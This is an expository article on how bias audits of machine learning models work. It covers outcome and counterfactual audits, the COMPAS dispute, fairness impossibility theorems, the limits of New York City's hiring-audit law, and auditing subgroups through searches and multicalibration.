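# Methods for auditing bias in machine learning models, with and without explanation techniques

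## What a bias audit has to show

A bias audit is an examination of a machine learning model to find out whether it treats groups of people differently, or relies on features that should not matter. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past cases, where an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Banks use such models to decide on loans, US courts use them in setting bail, employers use them to sift applications, and hospitals use them to read X-rays. The auditor may work for the company that owns the model, for an outside firm that the company pays, or for a regulator. Academics and journalists run audits too, often without the company's cooperation. Some audits are compulsory: Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, list several laws that require them, including New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers check automated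 hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year after that. (Disparate impact is the legal term for a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group than on another.)

What an audit has to show depends on what "bias" means, and researchers use the word loosely. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that researchers often defined bias differently even when they studied the same task. People who call a model biased are usually making one of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

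### Four claims

The simplest claim an auditor can make is that a model's outcomes for real people differ between groups. The standard example is COMPAS, which many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that race is not an input to COMPAS, yet in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. However, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes any mistakes cannot equalise both the rate of wrongful flags and the likelihood of reoffending at a given score, so an auditor who claims that outcomes differ has to say which outcome they mean.

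Auditors may instead claim that changing a person's protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or religion, for which law or custom restricts discrimination) changes the decision. Testing this claim requires an experiment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on pairs of loan applications that had the same finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, its response to the version it rejected described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its response to the other version said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

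The third claim, that a model relies on a spurious feature, need not involve groups of people. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count a feature as spurious if it goes with the right answer in the training data but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that produced the data. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it works by reading the hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. They also cite a real case close to this one, a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. In their own experiments, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child below puberty in a training set. To measure how far the resulting model depended on the tag, they took images without it that the model put in some other age class,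 added the tag, and counted how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model spurious if that happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class they tried.

The last kind of claim is that the model's internal representation links a group with something harmful. Language software stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Blodgett and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that names common among African Americans had embeddings closer to those of unpleasant words than names common among European Americans did. This finding doesn't show whether anyone loses a job or a loan because of the association. Researchers have often assumed that someone does. In the survey, 30 of the 146 papers gave unfair allocation of things like jobs and credit as a motivation,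 but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues still consider a system that demeans a group harmful, even if no decision ever follows from it.

### Bias and unfairness

None of these factual claims yet amounts to a charge of unfairness. It helps to use "bias" only for a systematic shift in a model's outputs tied to an attribute or a group, and to ask separately whether that shift is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word this way. The international standard ISO/IEC 24027, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), defines bias in much the same way, as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Under this usage, an unpleasant association inside a model is a reason to look for bias, but it becomes bias only when it changes an output.

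Many biases in this sense are ones nobody objects to. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that treating applicants differently is the whole purpose of a lending model. Technically, a bank that rejects people with very low incomes is doing the same thing as a bank that rejects people of one ethnicity, and the difference lies in a judgement about which grounds are acceptable. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that developers may even introduce one bias deliberately to cancel another.

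Blodgett and colleagues would resist separating the measurement from the judgement. They call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process", since anyone who looks for a particular shift has already assumed that it would be bad to find one. That seems right about the choice of question; auditors don't test whether a lender favours people who repay their debts, for example. It is less convincing about the answer, because the 3.7 points in the religion experiment are the same whether or not a reader objects to them. Their argument does support their advice to state why the behaviour would be harmful, in what way and to whom, so that readers can dispute the judgement without disputing the measurement.

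### One lender, two verdicts

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 0.4 × postcode + 0.6 × income

Postcode is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured area and 0 otherwise, and income is on a scale from 0 to 1. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the favoured area, compared with 20% in group B. The two groups have equal incomes. The lender has each applicant's race on file, but the formula does not use it.

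One auditor does an outcome audit, which compares the model's results between groups of real cases. The income terms are the same for both groups, so they cancel. The postcode term adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the average score of group A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to that of group B, a gap of 0.24. The gap in approval rates can be much larger once the lender sets a cut-off. If everyone has an income of 0.5, people in the favoured area score 0.7 and everyone else scores 0.3, so a lender who approves scores of 0.5 or more will lend to 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

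Another auditor runs a counterfactual test, which changes one attribute of an input, keeps the rest, and compares the decisions. She takes an applicant from group B, changes the recorded race to A, leaves postcode and income alone, and recalculates the score. It does not change, and it would not change for any other applicant, because the formula does not use race.

Both are correct, because they measured different quantities. The gap of 0.24 depends on both the formula and where people live, so it would vanish if the two groups were spread evenly over the city, even if the model stayed the same. The counterfactual test's result of zero depends only on the formula. The two audits can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the lender added 0.24 to the score of everyone in group B, the averages would match and the outcome audit would find no gap, but the counterfactual test would show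 that changing the race on file moves every applicant's score by 0.24.

The result depends on what "keeps the rest" means. One could argue that belonging to group B is part of the reason a person lives where they do, so changing their race should also change their postcode. If the applicant from group B is given group A's chances of living in the favoured area, the expected score rises by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), which is 0.24 again. An auditor can't tell from the arithmetic which version of the experiment is right.

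Postcode in this example is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. If the groups are the same size, four out of five people in the favoured area belong to group A. The formula doesn't show whether postcode is also a spurious feature, which depends on whether people in the favoured area repay more reliably than people elsewhere on the same income. A proxy can still predict repayment well, and a feature can be spurious without being a proxy for anything protected, as the hospital tag might be. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding what is spurious takes expertise in the subject. Deciding what counts as a proxy is harder still, because almost any input carries a little information about race or sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars have not settled when and why such an input should count as a proxy in the morally relevant sense.

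Lenders do use inputs of this kind. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a model at Earnest Operations that used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest settled and agreed to drop the variable. The settlement left the allegations unproved, but they resemble the postcode example in linking a neutral input to a gap between groups, without suggesting that the model used race itself.

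For decades, the US regulation on equal access to credit recognised an "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral factor in a credit score because of its effect on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April. Using a neutral criterion is now illegal only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The gap of 0.24 could have started a case under the old text, and the lender would have needed a legitimate reason for using postcode. A challenger now has to show what the lender intended, which neither auditor has measured. On 29 October, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit against the rule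 on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360 counts it as the second in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### What the auditor has to work with

Which of the four claims an auditor can test depends on what the model's owner provides. A record of past outputs is the least useful. If it includes each applicant's group, the auditor can compare outcomes across groups but cannot run an experiment. An experiment requires black-box access, which Cen and Alur define as the ability to query the model on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs, "but nothing further". The second auditor of the lending model needed only this access. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that it is the minimum any auditor should get.

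White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers its parts produce for a given input). Auditors generally need it to support claims about internal representations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes a further kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Training data can be the quickest way to find a spurious feature, since an auditor who has the X-rays may notice that every picture with a tag belongs to the same class. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own staff may see everything. How much access auditors need is disputed.

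At least for the claim about outcomes, access to a model's internals adds little. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes between two groups. They trained other networks to estimate those gaps, and varied how many queries and how many of a classifier's layers these networks could use. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was reasonably large, while access to the inner layers cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers suggest this is because a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs. These were toy models with five inputs each, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their size.

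The form of the output affects how many samples an auditor needs, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close an applicant came to the cutoff. In one case in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor who saw only the decisions needed 2,349 samples on average to reach a conclusion, compared with 708 for one who saw the model's logits, the raw scores behind the decisions.

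Explanation methods exist because nobody can read a neural network with billions of weights the way anyone can read the lending formula and see its weight on postcode. These techniques produce an account of why a model gave an output or of what it has learned. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Training-point ranking, which is less common, orders the training examples by their influence on a particular prediction. Feature visualisation uses optimisation to make an image that activates a chosen neuron or channel as strongly as possible. Concept-direction methods look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks a concept such as gender. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by giving a small change to the input that would have reversed it. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its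 answer, can also serve as an explanation, but Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as another output to check, not as a record of the model's internal process.

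## Outcome audits: comparing decisions and errors between groups

The arithmetic of an outcome audit is easy, but groups can be compared on several measures, and a model's results for two groups can be similar on one measure and very different on another.

### The measures

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose applicants for interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified in group A and 300 in group B. The model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

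| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

A group's selection rate is the share of all its applicants whom the model selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, which for group B is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule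 of thumb".

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. A "positive" is a case of whatever the model is meant to detect, so being marked positive helps a job applicant but hurts a defendant whom COMPAS marks as likely to reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model misses. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Calibration applies the same idea to models that output a probability. If a model is calibrated within groups, about 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 70% turn out to be positives.

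The model fails the four-fifths rule, even though qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in either group. Interviewers will also find that the selected applicants from group B are less often qualified than those from group A, which gives them a reason to discount the model's recommendations for group B.

### Why the measures conflict

The employer might try to close the gap in precision by raising group B's to 80%. If the model still selects 20% of group B's unqualified applicants, or 140 people, it would also have to select 560 qualified ones, and group B has only 300. The employer could instead select fewer unqualified people from group B. Selecting 60 instead of 140 raises precision to 80%, but group B's false positive rate falls to 8.6% while group A's stays at 20%. The impact ratio also worsens, from 0.76 to 0.60.

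Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group who are positives. Then in any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B about 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.2. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of p/(1 − p), their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model's selections are never wrong, in which case both rates are zero.

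Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They asked for calibration within groups, for the same average score among the positives of both groups, and for the same average score among the negatives of both groups. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

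p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With group A's base rate of 50%, x = 1 − y. With group B's base rate of 30%, x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the model predicts everyone perfectly. If the base rates are equal the conflict disappears, and even a useless model that gives everybody the same score will satisfy all three conditions.

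Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The proofs hold however the scores are produced, so they apply to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both results came from the argument over COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the audit that started it. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years, excluding some minor violations, as a reoffender, and any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

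Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had missed 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica should have compared precision instead, which is the share of flagged defendants who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's figures, precision differed little between the groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

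Chouldechova's equation shows how both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with roughly equal precision for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off.

However, the theorem accounts for only part of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. With ProPublica's counts, the equation shows that if precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, an effect partly offset by its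 slightly higher precision for Black defendants.

ProPublica also made a mistake in processing the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first covers only people who did not reoffend and the second only people who did. Precision covers both groups, so it depends on the reoffending rate. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects the precision figures that Northpointe's side relies on.

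Which measure should count depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average punishments then differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties are a year apart, ProPublica's rates imply that a Black defendant who would not have reoffended serves about two and a half months longer on average than a white one. Calibration also matters, because without it a judge has an incentive to treat two defendants with the same score differently by race. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration "clearly crucial" but think it may still be important to know when a score fails the other conditions.

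### Where the labels come from

All these measures except the selection rate and the impact ratio require the auditor to know the true outcome for each person. ProPublica used arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate is too high, and some people counted as correct high-risk predictions were no more dangerous than others who were not arrested. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) makes this point about the COMPAS data and adds that a model's true fairness may differ a lot from the results of an audit on biased data.

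In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so high overall accuracy could hide errors on darker-skinned people. They therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by gender and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

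After the companies released new versions, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that naming the companies helped, but the second audit reused the same photographs, so it can't show how much the products had improved on other faces. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification in its face software.

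Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found bias that came from the label, which was cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* examined a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's future cost. The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The model predicted cost well, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

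They then compared the same patients' health. At the score that qualified a patient for the programme automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A model that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were, even without race as an input. The researchers calculated that if equally ill patients had equal access to the programme, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

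The developer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The researchers could find the bias because they had medical records as well as scores and costs. An auditor with only the scores and costs would have missed it, because the original model had learned to predict cost.

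### The outcome test

Auditors often know the true outcome for only some people. A lender finds out whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have, so nobody can calculate its true and false positive rates directly. The outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, uses only the approved borrowers. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who do get loans should repay more often than other borrowers, so a higher repayment rate in a group is a sign of discrimination against it.

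However, the outcome test compares average repayment rates, while this kind of discrimination is a difference in the approval threshold. Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Half of the approved borrowers in group A have a 75% chance and half have a 95% chance, so 85% of them repay. In group B, half have a 75% chance and half have an 81% chance, so 78% repay. By the outcome test, the lender appears to have been lenient towards group B, even though it applied the same threshold to everyone.

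If the lender then raises the required chance of repayment to 80% for group B only, the borrowers with a 75% chance lose their loans, and the rest repay 81% of the time. That is below group A's 85%, so the test still suggests leniency towards group B, although the lender is now discriminating against it. An auditor would misjudge the hiring model in the same way, because its precision of 63% in group B looks like favouritism even though its error rates are equal.

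Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes all the borrowers above the bar, while only the marginal ones just above it show where the bar is. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, showed that this happens in practice. They studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where the bar is how suspicious an officer must be before searching a driver. Their "threshold test" estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the bar officers apply, and in some cases its results contradicted those of the outcome test. Its drawback is that the auditor must assume a shape for distributions that nobody can observe.

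### Missing group labels and small samples

Many records don't show which group each person belongs to. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits of hiring tools published under New York City's Local Law 144, and 83% of them were missing data on race or sex for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much missing demographic labels could change the impact ratios. For example, a group might have 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40, while another 50 applicants have no recorded race. In the extreme case, all 50 belong to this group. Its selection rate could then be as low as 27% (40/150) if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 60% (90/150) if it selected them all. If the most-selected group has a rate of 50%, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. In the audits that disclosed how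 many labels were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for the published ratios to be conclusive.

Auditors who have no group labels sometimes infer them. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so the CFPB and others have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are then three to one, a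 probability of 75%. In 2013 Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million to settle a federal case over car loans in which the government had estimated borrowers' race this way.

The errors in these guesses are systematic. An auditor may count as Black only those people whose estimated probability of being Black exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The people who pass it tend to live in heavily segregated neighbourhoods, which are often poorer, so their approval rates may be lower than those of Black applicants in general. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed how such thresholds can exaggerate or understate a gap between groups, depending on the conditions. They proposed weighting each person by the probability instead, but this can still give a wrong answer if approval is related to race among people with the same surname and address, as it would be under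 the direct discrimination that an auditor may be looking for.

Even with perfect labels, a small group makes the impact ratio unreliable. If a tool decided every application by tossing a fair coin, with 20 applicants in each of two groups, the lower selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, this would almost never happen. Chance can also hide a real difference. The hiring model's gap of 12 percentage points is far larger than the typical random variation with 1,000 applicants per group, but only slightly larger with 50.

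Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it bears the burden of proof. For small groups, the choice of assumption may decide the result, because data on 50 applicants will rarely be enough to overturn a presumption that the tool is fair or a presumption that it is unfair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports that seeing a model's richer outputs can save many queries for some measures, but saves few when the true gap is near the limit that the auditor is testing.

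### What the law requires auditors to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law does not require error rates, which can't be calculated without knowing which rejected applicants were qualified. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.3.

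Many hiring tools produce a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. The auditor of such a tool reports the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a larger disparity among high scorers. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the impact ratio for interviews is about 0.66.

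An audit also doesn't have to use the employer's own data. The rules let several employers pool their records, and they allow "test data" when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

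In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers obeyed the law. In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software "substantially assists" its decisions. If two companies use the same tool, but only one gives its output enough weight to meet that standard, only that company needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

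Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence that hiring tools rarely have a disparate impact, because employers have a reason not to publish bad results. Publishing one could help someone sue under federal or state discrimination law, while the city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews, audit firms told researchers that many tools fail the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

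In the larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants. There is a statistical case for the exemption, since ratios are erratic in small samples, but it means that the audits required by law can never reveal discrimination against these groups at most employers.

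New York City has done little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city's complaints line also misdirected 75% of their test calls. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a background in federal enforcement. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect the department to be more aggressive in general.

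Few American lawmakers have followed New York's example. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) reported that many AI bills had been drafted across the country, but that few had become law and those had limited reach. Federal policy has moved away from comparing outcomes. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and a year later the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a memo can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such claims themselves. One of the lawsuits Mills lists, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether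 the company that sells a screening tool can be liable for discrimination as well as the employer that uses it.

Under California regulations in force since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its software for bias. This gives employers a reason to run an audit even though no one requires it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that the state's regulators were paying more attention to such software.

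The European Union regulates the developer more than the employer. Its AI Act classes software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and developers must complete a "conformity assessment" of such a system before they sell it and again after any substantial change. Developers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves. They must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to be audited for compliance with that Act's own duties. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws often leave vague what it means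 to "audit" an AI system.

The AI Act addresses the problem of missing group labels. European data protection law restricts the use of information about race, religion or health, but the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process it, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias. The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other measure. The developer of the hiring model in the table could therefore report equal error rates, while an auditor working under New York's law would have to report an impact ratio of 0.76.

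## Searching for disadvantaged groups that nobody named in advance

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and its model approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Older | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds no gap in loan approval rates between men and women or between younger and older applicants, but young women are less than half as likely as young men to get a loan. New York City's hiring audits would miss a pattern like this because they cover combinations of sex and race but not age.

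*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though the problem can arise without anyone intending it. An auditor can check all four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, but 20 such attributes have more than a million combinations, and attributes such as income have no natural dividing line.

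### A second model as the auditor

Kearns and colleagues proposed using a second model to search for the group that fares worst. The auditor first has to limit which groups count, because any model that makes mistakes treats the people it got wrong worse than the rest. Kearns and colleagues considered only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. The rule might be a combination, such as "female and under 40", or a weighted sum of attributes that passes a threshold.

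Each group then gets a score:

violation = group's share of the population × difference between its approval rate and the overall rate

For young women, the score is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The model passes if no group scores above a limit set by the auditor. To audit false positive rates instead, the auditor applies the same method to people whose true outcome was negative.

Multiplying the gap by the group's share of the population stops the search from picking out a handful of people whose approval rate is extreme by chance. However, it also gives a 50-point gap for 1% of the population the same score, 0.005, as a one-point gap for half of it. An auditor who allows scores up to 0.01 would therefore pass a model that treats a small minority very badly.

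To find the group with the highest score, the auditor trains the second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the lending example, always guessing "approved" is right half the time. A rule that predicts rejection for young women and approval for everyone else is right 60% of the time, which shows that the lender's model rejects young women more often than other applicants. Kearns and colleagues proved that an algorithm that can find rules that predict the decisions better than chance can also find groups with large violations, and vice versa. The auditor doesn't need to know what other inputs the lender's model uses.

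The equivalence also shows that auditing is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a good predictive rule, even among simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so none can always find the worst-treated group either. Machine learning still works well on many real datasets, so an auditor can try ordinary learning methods, as Kearns and colleagues did with linear regression.

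Linear regression would fail on the lending example. It gives one weight to sex and one to age, and because neither makes a difference on its own, both weights come out as zero. Adding a column for "young woman" would solve this, but the auditor would have to think of young women first. A more flexible learning method could find the pattern without that column, though it would need more data to avoid finding patterns that aren't there. An audit of this kind can therefore show that a violation is at least a certain size, but can't rule out a larger one.

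*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the problem occurs in real data. The researchers used four datasets to train models to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute at a time. On three of the four, these models had much larger fairness violations for subgroups than models trained with the subgroup auditor's help. The exception was a dataset about who passes the bar exam.

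Another of the datasets covered 1,994 US communities, and the task was to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Training with the auditor cut the largest violation it could find from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. A violation of 0.026 could mean a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a tenth of the population. The researchers also directly checked 400 subgroups defined only by the percentages of white and Black residents, and the violations had nearly disappeared there too. All these results are for the data the models were trained on, so the gaps could be larger on new cases.

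### Multicalibration

Calibration within groups has a similar weakness. Suppose half the members of a group have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other half have a 30% chance. A model that gives everyone in the group a score of 60% is calibrated for the group as a whole, but if the lender requires 70%, the reliable half can't borrow.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger condition called multicalibration. The model must be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection, such as all groups above a certain size that a short rule can pick out from the data. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve a protected attribute. If a short rule can tell reliable borrowers from the others, a multicalibrated model can't give all borrowers the same score.

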